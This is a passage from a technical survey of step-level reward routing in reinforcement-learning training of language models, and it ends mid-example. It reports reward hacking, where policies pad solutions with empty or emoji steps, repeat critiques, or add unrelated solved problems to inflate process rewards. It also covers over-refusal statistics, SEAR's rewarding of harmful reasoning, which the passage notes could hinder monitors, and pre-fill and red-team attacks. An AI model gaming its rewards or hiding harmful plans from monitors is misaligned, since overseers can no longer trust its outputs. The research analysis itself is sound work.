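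Adding the tool reward to the summary tokens made little difference once the tool tokens had only their own reward. This fits the theory, which predicts that rewarding tokens for something that happened before them only adds noise. Removing the summary reward from the tool tokens helped by 3.9 to 7.1 points, even though it ignores the real effect of those tokens on the summary reward. In this task, either the noise mattered more than that effect, or the judge's ratings were a poor guide to whether the agent completed the task.

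The version in the third row did worst of the four with separate normalization, even though it drops only the reward that a segment can't influence. It should have been the best if preserving the true gradient of the combined reward mattered most. Its exact rank is uncertain because its τ²-Bench scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the three runs.

The quality of a reward can matter much more than where it is applied. Zhan and colleagues also tested ToolPO, which gives tool tokens a local reward on top of an outcome reward shared by all tokens. The 7B model succeeded on 20.0 percent of Toucan tasks when an AI judge provided the outcome reward, and on 77.4 percent when a fixed rule based on the reference calls replaced the judge, with the rest of the method unchanged.

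### Keeping part of the final reward

A compromise is to give each segment a mixture of its own reward and the final one. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, do this for models that answer questions about the positions of objects in images. A response first describes the objects and their depth, then reasons about them, and then gives an answer. The advantage for each of the first two segments is

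$$\hat A_{\text{segment}}=\alpha\,A_{\text{local}}+(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{outcome}}$$

The local reward measures how accurately the description matches the image or, for the reasoning segment, whether the reasoning leads to the right answer without the image. The outcome reward covers correctness and format, and it is the only reward the answer segment gets. With α = 0.3, most of the weight remains on the outcome reward.

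In the earlier search example, pure routing chose the broad search because it scored 1.0 and the narrow one scored 0.8. If the summary score serves as the outcome, mixing with α = 0.3 gives the broad search 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 and the narrow one 0.87. The narrow search, which is the better one, scores higher for any α below about 0.78.

Zhou and colleagues trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks:

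| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No intermediate rewards | 65.15% |
| Intermediate rewards, without segment-level credit | 65.24% |
| Segment-level credit, α = 0.3 | 67.94% |
| Segment-level credit, α = 0.5 | 66.79% |
| Segment-level credit, α = 0.7 | 66.18% |

Extra rewards alone added almost nothing, but assigning them to segments added 2.7 points. Weighting the local rewards too heavily reduced the gain. The table doesn't include pure routing (α = 1). The main results use the best of several checkpoints, which can overstate a method's performance if its scores fluctuate.

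SCOUT benefited from sending the final reward back to earlier segments, while SLCA-GRPO benefited from blocking it. This may be because their rewards measure different things. SCOUT's final reward checks the answer, and describing the image accurately is only a means to answering correctly. In SLCA-GRPO, the early reward already measures whether the agent made the right calls, while the later one rates the summary. An early segment probably needs the final reward when its own reward doesn't fully measure what the task requires.

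### Accuracy against length

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, try to shorten responses without the usual loss of accuracy by routing the incentive for efficiency to a single token. The first token of each response selects either full reasoning or a short answer. Choosing full reasoning earns

$$r_{\text{think}}=-\big[\alpha(\mathrm{Acc}_a-\gamma)+(1-\alpha)(\mathrm{Acc}_a-\mathrm{Acc}_t)\big]$$

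where Acc<sub>a</sub> and Acc<sub>t</sub> are the model's accuracies on that problem with short answers and with full reasoning, and γ is the accuracy that a short answer should reach. Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. If both modes are right 95 percent of the time, choosing to reason costs 0.075. If short answers are right 20 percent of the time and full reasoning 60 percent, it earns 0.5.

The first token also gets the correctness reward, since the choice of mode affects whether the answer is right. Later tokens get only that reward. Withholding the other reward from them is safe because they can't change the mode the model has already chosen. Training forces half the responses to each problem into each mode so that the model learns about both.

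These are the average results for Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on correctness alone | 63.3% | 1,540 |
| TLMRE, an earlier efficiency method | 61.0% | 1,299 |
| ARM, an earlier efficiency method | 61.7% | 1,131 |
| ADaPT, choosing its own mode | 62.7% | 1,031 |
| ADaPT, always reasoning | 63.7% | 1,569 |
| ADaPT, always answering briefly | 57.9% | 423 |

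ADaPT used a third fewer tokens than GRPO, and its average accuracy was 0.6 points lower. Its full reasoning was as long and as accurate as GRPO's, so it saved tokens by using full reasoning less often. Accuracy fell more on Olympiad problems, from 39.5 to 35.8 percent. The forced sampling of both modes may also have contributed to the results.

In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead reward parts of the reasoning separately. Models often reach a correct answer, reconsider, and end with a wrong one, and GRPO then penalizes the whole response. Their method, DASH, divides the reasoning wherever the model commits to an answer. After the first answer, it rewards segments that lead to a correct answer and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one. Text before the first answer gets a small positive advantage if the model found the right answer and later abandoned it.

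A 4-billion-parameter model trained with DASH averaged 59.45 percent accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.13 percent for Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Response length barely changed, but the model abandoned an approach 1.07 times per response instead of 1.80. Accuracy rose 4.1 points on one benchmark but fell 2.8 on another.

Segment-level credit alone was not enough to improve accuracy. DASH also gives a response partial credit if it contained the right answer at some point, which changes the score of the whole response. In a version built on ordinary GRPO, removing this partial credit lowered accuracy from 57.5 to 54.6 percent, below the 56.95 percent of GRPO alone.

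### Unclear boundaries

Routing requires a way to tell where each segment ends. Pavlenko and colleagues have the model mark each segment with tags. SLCA-GRPO treats everything the model writes after the last tool result as the summary, including any reasoning. Neither rule suits responses that mix functions, such as code with explanations inside it. DASH needs answers that a program can find and check, so it doesn't suit open-ended writing.

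Human labels don't fully solve the problem. The annotators for Fine-Grained RLHF rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, though they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore scored fixed units of text instead of the spans the annotators had marked.

A segment can also be missing: if an agent answers without making a required tool call, the response has no tool tokens to penalize. Zhan and colleagues instead apply a penalty of −0.5 to the summary. When they removed both this penalty and the ordinary summary reward, the model skipped the call in 14.2 percent of responses, compared with 0.4 percent under the full method.

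Even clear tags don't guarantee that the model does each task in the segment meant for it. In one example from Pavlenko and colleagues, a model trained with routing submitted the wrong answer, 7/2, to a geometry problem. While assessing its confidence, it reworked the problem and got the correct answer, 14/3. It reported a suitably low confidence of 0.15 in its submitted answer, but the correctness reward didn't apply to the segment containing the correction.

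## Direct tests on safety and other opposed goals

In most of the experiments so far, a good response could satisfy every reward. In June 2026, Kim and Kumar tested a harder case, using the same safety classifier to reward harmful content in the model's reasoning and its absence from the answer. This pair of objectives should be among the most likely to need separate step-level rewards.

### The case for exploring unsafe interpretations

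The method is meant to reduce over-refusal. Kim and Kumar argue that a model given an ambiguous request should think through the dangerous readings as well as the innocent ones, much as a model solving a math problem can try a wrong approach and recover. They say current models' reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made.

As evidence, they gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and scored the reasoning and the answers with OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that rates text for several kinds of harm. For most prompts, the reasoning stayed in the least harmful of five bands. When the reasoning was more harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

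This is good evidence that the models recover poorly from harmful reasoning, but weaker evidence of rubber-stamping because, as Kim and Kumar acknowledge, the prompts were not ambiguous. A model that recognizes a plainly harmful request has little reason to explore it.

### Model and rewards

Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), starts from a model built for TARS, an earlier method for teaching models to reason about safety (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*). Half of the training prompts are harmful, and the rest are harmless, mostly ordinary instructions with some requests that only look risky.

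Let *M* be the classifier's highest score in any category of harm, *z* the reasoning and *y* the answer. On a harmful prompt, the two rewards are

$$r_h(z)=\min\big(M(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_s(y)=1-M(y)$$

The reward for reasoning is capped at 0.3, so a score of 0.2 earns 0.2, while scores of 0.3 and 0.8 both earn 0.3. This removes any incentive to score above 0.3. An answer that scores 0.05 earns 0.95.

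On a harmless prompt, the whole response gets one helpfulness reward, which is the average of a general reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the model refused. So even SEAR uses an ordinary outcome reward for half its prompts, and this is the only reward that directly discourages over-refusal.

Training uses GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

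### Three training schemes

Kim and Kumar tried three ways of applying the two rewards on harmful prompts:

| Scheme | Reward for each token | Responses left out of the update | Harmfulness of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Both rewards added together | None | Kept growing |
| Summed and filtered | Both rewards added together | Those with fully safe answers | Fell |
| Segment rewards | Only the reward for its own segment | Those with an answer advantage of zero | Rose, then stayed in range |

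Answers to harmful prompts became about equally safe under all three schemes. Under the summed scheme, answer safety stopped improving early, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar attribute these failures to the model learning the two objectives at different speeds and to the KL penalty covering both kinds of prompt.

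They added the filter to correct the difference in speed, but it did the opposite of what they intended and made the reasoning less harmful. Their explanation is that harmful reasoning and unsafe answers usually occur together, so a model that learns to avoid one also avoids the other.

The covariance law can account for both failures. Let σ<sub>h</sub> and σ<sub>s</sub> be the standard deviations of the reasoning and answer rewards, and ρ their correlation. Under the summed reward, the push on harmful reasoning is proportional to

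$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_h,\,r_h+r_s)=\sigma_h^2+\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_s$$

Suppose σ<sub>h</sub> is 0.1 and ρ is −0.5. While answers still vary widely in safety (σ<sub>s</sub> = 0.3), the covariance is −0.005 and the reasoning becomes less harmful. Once nearly all answers are safe (σ<sub>s</sub> = 0.05), the covariance is +0.0075 and the reasoning becomes more harmful. Filtering out the safe answers keeps σ<sub>s</sub> high enough that the covariance stays negative. With segment rewards, the covariance is σ<sub>h</sub>², which is always positive, so the reasoning should become more harmful from the start.

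The cap doesn't prevent the growth, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose eight answers are equally safe, seven have reasoning scores at the cap of 0.3, and the eighth scores 0.28. The seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65, the same as if the eighth had scored 0.1. Training keeps pushing the model away from milder reasoning, and nothing penalizes scores far above 0.3.

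### Did the segment rewards or the filter stabilize training?

Segment rewards can explain why the reasoning became more harmful, as intended, but they don't explain well why it then stopped. When all the answers in a group are equally safe, the totals differ only through the reasoning reward. Normalizing the totals then gives the reasoning tokens exactly the same advantages as normalizing the reasoning reward alone, so the two schemes encourage harmful reasoning equally.

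The new filter can explain the difference. It skips responses whose answer advantage is zero, so a group whose answers are all equally safe causes no update. It is unclear how often this happens, because the classifier's scores are continuous, so exact ties may be rare.

Two runs would help settle the question, one with segment rewards and no filter, and one with summed rewards and the new filter. Kim and Kumar report neither, and their appendices contain no ablation of the cap, the filter or the separate normalization. The claim that step-level rewards are "crucial" therefore rests on a comparison that changed the filter, where the rewards apply and how they are normalized.

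*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) stabilized a summed reward by changing its weights. It trains an image-and-text model to ask clarifying questions before answering. The total reward adds terms for safety, helpfulness and efficiency, and subtracts a penalty for over-refusal. When the safety and over-refusal weights were nearly equal, the model oscillated between over-refusal and unsafe compliance, so the researchers made the safety weight much larger. In SEAR, a smaller weight on harmful reasoning would probably help less, because GRPO's normalization cancels the weight once all the answers in a group are equally safe.

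Segment rewards also didn't remove all instability. Kim and Kumar averaged four runs because they expected the kind of oscillation seen in two-player games, which can also occur when training with a changing multiplier. They averaged the baselines the same way, which makes the comparison fair but hides how much single runs differ.

### Benchmark results

The main benchmark score combines safety and compliance. Safety is the share of attacks that a model resists when automated methods disguise harmful requests or add text to them. Compliance is the share of harmless but risky-looking prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

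Kim and Kumar also ran a pre-fill attack, in which another model starts the reasoning with a few harmful sentences. The last two columns give the average safety of the answers on two sets of harmful prompts, ClearHarm and Fortress.

| Training | Safety and compliance combined | Pre-fill, ClearHarm | Pre-fill, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward alone | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Summed rewards | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
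| Segment rewards (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

SEAR did best on all three measures. Its combined score was also higher than the 0.909 scored by a TARS model with 7 billion parameters, and it had the highest average among the three training methods on tests of general ability.

Summed rewards raised the combined score by 0.018, and segment rewards raised it by another 0.020, so adding the reasoning reward accounts for nearly half of the gain. On the pre-fill attack, summed rewards account for most of the gain, with 0.025 of 0.032 on ClearHarm and 0.029 of 0.046 on Fortress. A large part of SEAR's improvement therefore came from the new information in the reasoning reward, and this part appeared even though training with summed rewards went wrong.

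The combined score is also lenient on models that trade one goal for the other. It is the quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared scores), which is higher for uneven scores than for even ones with the same average. A model with 1.00 for safety and 0.80 for compliance gets 0.906, slightly more than a model with 0.90 for both. A model that refuses everything and resists every attack still gets 0.71.

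Each score comes from a single averaged model and has no error estimate, so a gap of 0.02 could be no larger than the difference between two such models trained in the same way. The same classifier provided both the training rewards and the pre-fill scores, which could favour all three trained models over models that never trained on it. The model is small and each response has only two segments, so the results may not carry over to large models or to agents that take many steps.

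### The objection to rewarding harmful reasoning

A model writes its answer after its reasoning, so harmful reasoning can lead to a harmful answer. *AdvChain* (2025) describes a "snowball effect", in which a small early error in the reasoning grows until the model can't correct itself. Kim and Kumar found a similar pattern in the four open models they tested.

The reasoning can also do harm directly. In one published example, SEAR develops a harmful plan over several paragraphs before it refuses, and anyone who can see the reasoning can read the plan. If harmful reasoning were routine, it would also be harder for a monitor to detect a model that really intends harm.

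Kim and Kumar reply that the final answer is what matters, and that harmful reasoning is useful only if it helps the model reach the right answer. The pre-fill results support this, since SEAR recovered from harmful reasoning more often than the other models did. They also checked that the model wasn't producing irrelevant toxic text to earn the reward. Given only the reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash always picked the original prompt from ten candidates.

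They concede that the reasoning itself could be harmful and that other kinds of exploration may work better. The experiment also doesn't show that harmful content is what reduces over-refusal, because their classifier gives a high score to harmful content but not to a careful comparison of interpretations.

As an alternative, *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) trains a model to recover from flawed reasoning written by another model. The inserted reasoning is unsafe for harmful prompts and overcautious for harmless ones. Only the tokens after the insertion count in the update, which teaches the model to recover without rewarding it for producing flawed reasoning itself. This removes the conflict between the reasoning and answer rewards, so they don't need to be kept separate.

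*AdvChain* takes a similar approach, using supervised training on reasoning that contains mistakes and corrects them. Kim and Kumar tested their own supervised version, which did worse than SEAR, especially against attacks. They did not compare SEAR with reinforcement learning on inserted reasoning, which would better test whether harmful reasoning needs a reward.

### Scoring an agent's search queries

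A search agent can act unsafely before it answers, by looking up harmful information. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) first measured how much search increases the risk of unsafe answers. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B answered unsafely 16.2 percent of the time without search and 29.1 percent with it. After the model was trained to answer factual questions correctly, the rate was 32.4 percent. Answers were more often unsafe when the agent had searched, especially when one of its queries was unsafe.

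The method trains on about 79,000 factual questions and 12,000 harmful requests together. A correct answer to a factual question earns 1. For a harmful request, an unsafe answer earns −1.5, and a safe one earns between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it is. An AI judge also scores each search query made in response to a harmful request, giving +1 if it is safe and −3.5 if it isn't. Scores for later queries count slightly less.

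The agent receives the query reward at the last token of the query. The main experiments train with PPO, which passes later rewards back to earlier tokens, so the reward for the final answer still affects how the query is trained. The method therefore adds feedback at a specific step but doesn't use routing.

The method multiplies the query reward by 0.01, so an unsafe first query subtracts only 0.035 points, while the scores for final answers span 5.5 points. The penalty for an unsafe query is much larger than the bonus for a safe one, so a first search raises the expected query reward only if the query has a more than 78 percent chance of being safe.

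The researchers removed parts of the reward one at a time. Each cell below gives results on three sets of harmful requests: the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, StrongREJECT, and WildTeaming, whose requests are written to get around safety training.

| Training of the 7B agent | Unsafe answers | Requests that led to a search |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions only | 32.4%, 36.3%, 87.3% | 72.8%, 68.6%, 62.5% |
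| Full SafeSearch reward | 2.2%, 0.2%, 1.9% | 21.8%, 4.9%, 8.5% |
| No query reward | 8.9%, 5.8%, 3.6% | 41.9%, 27.9%, 31.5% |
| No helpfulness reward | 2.6%, 1.6%, 1.9% | 31.9%, 19.9%, 12.5% |
| Neither | 3.0%, 0.2%, 0.3% | 15.3%, 1.4%, 1.9% |

Most of the safety gain came from the final reward, which alone cut unsafe answers on the first set from 32.4 to 8.9 percent. Adding the query reward lowered them by a further 1.7 to 6.7 points on all three sets and made safe answers more helpful on two. Accuracy on factual questions stayed the same on one test and rose by two to four points on two others, one of which had only 125 questions.

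The query reward's benefit depended on the helpfulness reward. When safe answers earned a fixed score regardless of helpfulness, adding the query reward increased unsafe answers on two of the three sets. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues suggest that a safety reward alone teaches the agent to refuse and stop searching, while the query reward encourages it to search again. The helpfulness reward gives the agent a reason to search in response to harmful requests, and adding the query reward to it cut the share of requests that led to a search by 48 to 82 percent. The step-level reward was thus most useful when the final reward created a conflict between searching and staying safe.

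Simply blocking unsafe queries worked much less well. In the agent trained only on factual questions, blocking them lowered unsafe answers by 1.9 to 5.2 points. The query reward probably helps by changing how the agent handles the whole request, not just by removing bad queries.

### How reliable is the query result?

Such a small reward had a surprisingly large effect, so chance is a possible explanation. The reported margins of error come from three runs per system. Even the untrained models have them, which suggests that the researchers repeated the evaluation and not the training. They tried several other weights for the query reward, and all of them gave safer and more helpful results than a weight of zero. This makes chance less likely, though every comparison uses the same zero-weight result.

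The choice of judge is a bigger concern. GPT-OSS-20B scored both the training responses and the final evaluation, and it agreed with human safety labels 89.1 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with those labels 94.3 percent of the time. When it judged the full method instead, the measured rates of unsafe answers on the three test sets rose from 2.2, 0.2 and 1.9 percent to 7.2, 5.9 and 15.7 percent. These are still far below the rates of 34.5, 40.6 and 91.5 percent for the agent trained only on factual questions. But the difference between the two judges' results is about as large as the effect of the query reward on the first two sets and much larger on the third. Claude did not judge the version without that reward.

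The study also measured over-refusal on 300 harmless prompts that look risky. The refusal rate was 5.4 percent before training, 12.1 percent after training with the full reward and 27.3 percent after training without the helpfulness reward. Rewarding helpful answers therefore limited over-refusal. The study gives no rate for training without the query reward, so that reward's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

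Step-level feedback did not make every version of the training stable. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues found GRPO less stable than PPO. For GRPO, they used a KL coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.01 and added a penalty to keep the probabilities of some tokens from falling. With these changes, GRPO reached similar levels of safety.

### Separate output layers for separate goals

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) covers a wider range of goals. Its framework, MAHALO, trains models to score intermediate steps in mathematics, general conversation and programming lessons, and also trains a language model on several objectives at once. These two parts are largely separate, and most of the step-level scoring happens after training, when the language model is in use.

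The kind of step-level model depends on the task:

- In mathematics, the target for each step combines an existing process reward model's score with the results of five attempts to finish the solution from there. A correct result counts for less the further away it is.
- For helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, there are no clear steps, so a reward model trained on complete responses scores partial ones.
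- In tutoring, an AI judge labels the dialogue up to a given turn, and the step-level model learns from those labels.

The language model itself trains with DPO on fixed pairs of responses. All objectives share one network, but each has its own *head*, a final layer that turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. A pair labelled for honesty updates only the honesty head and the shared network. After training, an operator can choose one head or average several.

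This separates the objectives by output layer, whereas reward routing separates them by position in the response. The mathematics pairs compare whole solutions, and most of their labels don't come from step-level scores. The step-level models choose the training pairs only in tutoring, where each pair consists of two complete replies.

### MAHALO's training results

The table compares the average of all heads with two methods that use a single head. One pools all the preference pairs, and the other, MODPO, trains on a weighted combination of the objectives.

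| Measure | Before training | Pooled pairs | MODPO | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | 71.1% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics: engagement | 50.1% | 71.6% | 73.7% | 87.3% |
| Tutoring: accuracy | 65.6% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Tutoring: engagement | 32.2% | 44.6% | 36.0% | 45.1% |
| Helpfulness | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.618 | 0.639 |
| Honesty | 0.304 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.369 |
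| Truthfulness | 0.189 | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.248 |

Separate heads mainly improved the subjective measures. Accuracy in mathematics was no better than with the other methods, and accuracy in tutoring was slightly worse. The large gain in engagement may be partly an artefact of the judge, because the same AI model labelled the training pairs and scored the results. Human reviewers found a smaller gain than the judge did on a sample of 100 problems. By majority vote, they rated 64 percent of the original model's solutions and 87 percent of the trained model's as engaging, compared with 46 and 85 percent for the judge.

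Helpfulness and honesty usually agree in this dataset, with a correlation of 0.715, so Shen and colleagues also trained on 7,500 pairs in which the more helpful response was the less honest one. Pooling these pairs reduced honesty from 0.304 to 0.073. Separate heads raised it to 0.353, but they were not needed to avoid the drop, because MODPO reached 0.339 using a weighted combination and one head, with about the same helpfulness.

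The only reinforcement learning run among these comparisons used PPO on an equally weighted sum of the three normalized rewards. Helpfulness rose to 0.676, the highest of any training method, while honesty fell to 0.292 and truthfulness to 0.146, both below their starting values. Again, a combined reward improved one objective and worsened others. This result doesn't show that step-level rewards would have prevented the decline, because no PPO run used them and the better-balanced results came from a different algorithm.

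### Results from guiding the model in use

*Guided decoding* leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes five candidates for the next step and continues from the one that a step-level model scores highest.

In mathematics, choosing among candidates by their step-level scores raised accuracy from 68.5 to 79.9 percent, while training with separate heads raised it by 1.4 points. The starting points differ slightly because the model generates text differently in the two settings. Combining the two methods gave 80.0 percent accuracy and an engagement score of 85.5 percent. For goals that a program can check, the step-level scores were therefore far more useful for choosing among candidates than the preference pairs were for training.

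Choosing steps for one goal can still harm another. Guiding the mathematics model toward accuracy lowered engagement from 51.3 to 45.5 percent. In tutoring, accuracy rose from 64.0 to 71.3 percent while engagement fell from 33.8 to 26.6 percent. When the goals mostly agreed, as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness did, guiding a model toward any one of them improved all three.

These results provide little evidence about training stability. Guided decoding doesn't update the model's weights, so the model can't learn to exploit the scores and its objectives can't drift.

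### Separating density, location and information

The studies differ in what changed between the versions they compare:

| Comparison | New information | More scores per response | Scores moved to other tokens | Another change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kumar: summed rewards or answer reward alone | Yes | No | No | – |
| Kim and Kumar: segment or summed rewards | No | Slightly | Yes | Normalization, filter |
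| Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues: with or without query reward | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Shen and colleagues: separate heads or pooled pairs | No | No | No | Output layers |

The SafeSearch comparison varies both the density of the reward and the information in it. Without the query reward, the agent receives no judge scores for its queries. A fairer test of step-level placement would use the query scores in both versions, but in one version add them to the reward at the end of the response. If both versions did equally well, the benefit would come from the information in the scores rather than their timing.

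*FaithMed* (2026) comes closer to this test. It trains models to answer medical questions and scores how well their reasoning uses evidence. Step-level process rewards raised accuracy by 9.2 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 8.7 points for one with 4 billion. When the models were first trained on worked examples, the rewards added 6.1 and 5.3 points. A process reward applied to the whole episode helped in some cases without this initial training, but its benefit was small or negative when the models had received the training.

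This favours placing each score at the step it applies to, with two reservations. The step-level version also compares each step with similar steps from other responses, so it changes the normalization as well as the location of the scores. Good use of evidence should also help a model answer medical questions correctly, so the two rewards aren't opposed in the way SEAR's are.

*SafeCap* (2026) separates the effect of extra reward information from the effect of normalization on a safety task. It trains models that handle images and text, with one reward for the answer and another for a caption of the image, each normalized separately. Removing the caption reward lowered safety by 1.1 to 2.5 points and usefulness by 1.2 to 2.4 points. Normalizing the rewards jointly also lowered safety in every test, and usefulness in all but one. The caption reward and separate normalization therefore both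 helped, even though safety and usefulness can conflict.

Density alone has the weakest support. In MAHALO's mathematics experiments, scoring at natural breaks in the reasoning gave 79.9 percent accuracy with about seven scored steps per solution, while scoring every 64 tokens gave 73.0 percent with about nine. The fixed intervals could split a sentence or an equation, so the extra scores were often for incomplete steps. The result comes from guided decoding, but it agrees with CARL's advantage over token-level PPO in training search agents.

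## What dense rewards cost and how they fail

Every extra score takes compute to produce, and a model can learn to raise the score without doing better work. Comparing methods after the same number of updates ignores the extra compute, which can be large enough to reverse the result.

### The price of sampled continuations

In November 2026, Singh and colleagues compared training methods at equal compute, using 1,668 training runs on six small models. They fixed each study's hypotheses and main comparisons in writing beforehand. They tested dense rewards on four of the models, all from the Qwen family.

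The main dense reward in these experiments estimates progress from sampled continuations. It cuts each response at five points, has the model complete it four times from each point, and credits each segment with the change in the success rate. On average, the continuations start halfway through the response, so all twenty together add about as much text as ten more responses. They accounted for 91 percent of all generated tokens. On the same token budget, training with the dense reward made 50 updates, compared with 584 for outcome-only GRPO.

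After equal numbers of updates, the dense reward led by 1.5 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With equal compute, it was far behind, even with fewer continuations:

| Continuations from each cut | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.3 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

The deficit is smaller at equal training time than at equal token counts because the model generates the continuations but never trains on them, so they take less time per token. On the three Qwen3 models, the deficit at equal token counts was 8 to 10 points.

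These time comparisons stop early in GRPO's run, when the dense-reward run has used up its token budget. A further study allowed longer responses and gave each method as much time as GRPO needed to use its full token budget. With four continuations per cut, the dense reward still trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. With one, it trailed by 1.1, which could be chance. Reusing each batch for four updates, as in the earlier method VinePPO, also left it 1.1 points behind, and adding the continuations to the training data left it 5.2 behind.

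Learned critics avoid the continuations by predicting success from the model's internal state. With the same number of tokens, one version finished 0.4 points behind GRPO and another finished 0.7 points ahead. But fitting the critic increased training time by nearly a quarter, and with the same training time, the two versions trailed GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

Choosing better prompts used compute more effectively. Training on problems the model was predicted to solve about half the time raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, though GRPO with twice the initial learning rate did nearly as well.

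### What the comparison leaves open

The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and every task was a mathematics problem with a numerical answer. In the main experiment, a limit of 380 tokens cut off 73 percent of the untrained model's responses, so each run partly learned to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points instead of 14.3. Singh and colleagues also adapted published methods to their own training system, so the original versions might do better.

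The study also had only one objective. Its continuations estimate the chance of a correct answer, which the outcome reward already measures, so they add no information about a second goal. GRPO did better largely because it made more updates, which helps only if the updates go in the right direction. If a combined reward has a negative covariance with safety, more updates would probably reduce safety further.

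Methods for conflicting goals also tend to use scores that need less compute. Kim and Kumar's classifier processes the reasoning and the answer of each response, and SafeSearch's judge processes each query. Neither requires the model to generate continuations, though a large judge still takes time to run.

A segment score can even come from the final answer. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow each reasoning step with a short critique and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The critique reward is 1 if the last verdict matches whether the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. It applies only to the critique tokens, so the model can't earn it by writing solutions that are easier to judge.

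The critique reward raised the share of its own wrong answers that the model recognized from 21.2 to 42.6 percent, but lowered the share of correct answers it accepted from 95.7 to 89.8 percent. The reward required no sampling beyond the critiques themselves.

### Too much weight on an accurate reward

A dense reward can point in the right direction and still ruin training. Singh and colleagues isolated the part of the dense reward's update that no reweighting of whole responses could produce, then compared it with their estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy fastest. The average cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. Shuffling the scores within each response reduced the similarity to about zero.

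They then added the dense reward to GRPO's advantage at several weights, with a higher learning rate than in the comparison above. At weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, accuracy stayed within three points of GRPO's. At a weight of 5, it ended 12.4 points lower.

During training at the high weight, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent while entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58. The KL divergence from the original model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Response length hardly changed, so padding doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The direction also remained accurate, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.969 in checks during the run.

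A gradient describes the effect of a very small step from the current policy, but training takes many larger steps. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model over-optimized the reward. Whatever the cause, developers can't tell from the direction of an update how much weight the reward can safely have. They have to train with several weights and measure the results.

### How models exploit step scores

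A process reward model can also be wrong, and a policy trained on its scores will exploit the errors. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added step scores to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The policy learned to write many short, empty steps. In one response, a step with only an emoji scored 0.20 and a step with only the word "nothing" scored 0.13. That response earned a total of 146.42, so the reward for a correct answer hardly mattered.

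Other models repeat themselves. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques resembling human ones. Late in training, it wrote the same critique over and over, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *Chart-RVR* (2025) reports that a model that reads charts repeated identical steps, and warns that training may never recover from this.

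How a model exploits the reward depends on how the step scores enter it. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward formulas with a process reward model that produces a judgement of each step, with an explanation, and then a verdict on the whole solution. Accuracy is the average over three sets of mathematics problems. The last column gives the exploit that appeared when the researchers left out safeguards such as format rules and step penalties.

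| Use of the judgements | Accuracy | Exploit without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | 41.1% | Adding an unrelated, solved problem |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of correct steps | Lowest of the four | Splitting the work into more steps |
| 80% verdict, 20% step rewards divided by the number of steps | 41.2% | Putting everything in one step |
| Verdict, but no update for steps whose judgement contradicts it | 44.0% | Splitting the work into more steps |

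The first exploit cut accuracy to nearly zero, because the judge gave full marks for the added problem. With the second formula, one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. If one of five steps is wrong, the share of correct steps is 80 percent, and adding fifteen trivial steps raises it to 95 percent without fixing the error.

The fourth formula scored about three points higher than the first, which suggests that step judgements can help when they determine which tokens to update. Two of the three problem sets are small, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

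A model can exploit a flawed judge even when the judge scores each response only once. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate the reasoning of each solution as a whole with 0, 0.5 or 1. When this was the only reward, accuracy on Olympiad problems first rose to 44.0 percent, but then responses became much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum.

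### When a sum pays for extra steps

Suppose response A has three sound steps that score 0.9 each and reaches the right answer, which earns another 1. Response B has two sound steps at 0.9, a mistake at 0.4 and ten empty steps at 0.5, and its answer is wrong. The ranking depends on how the step scores are combined:

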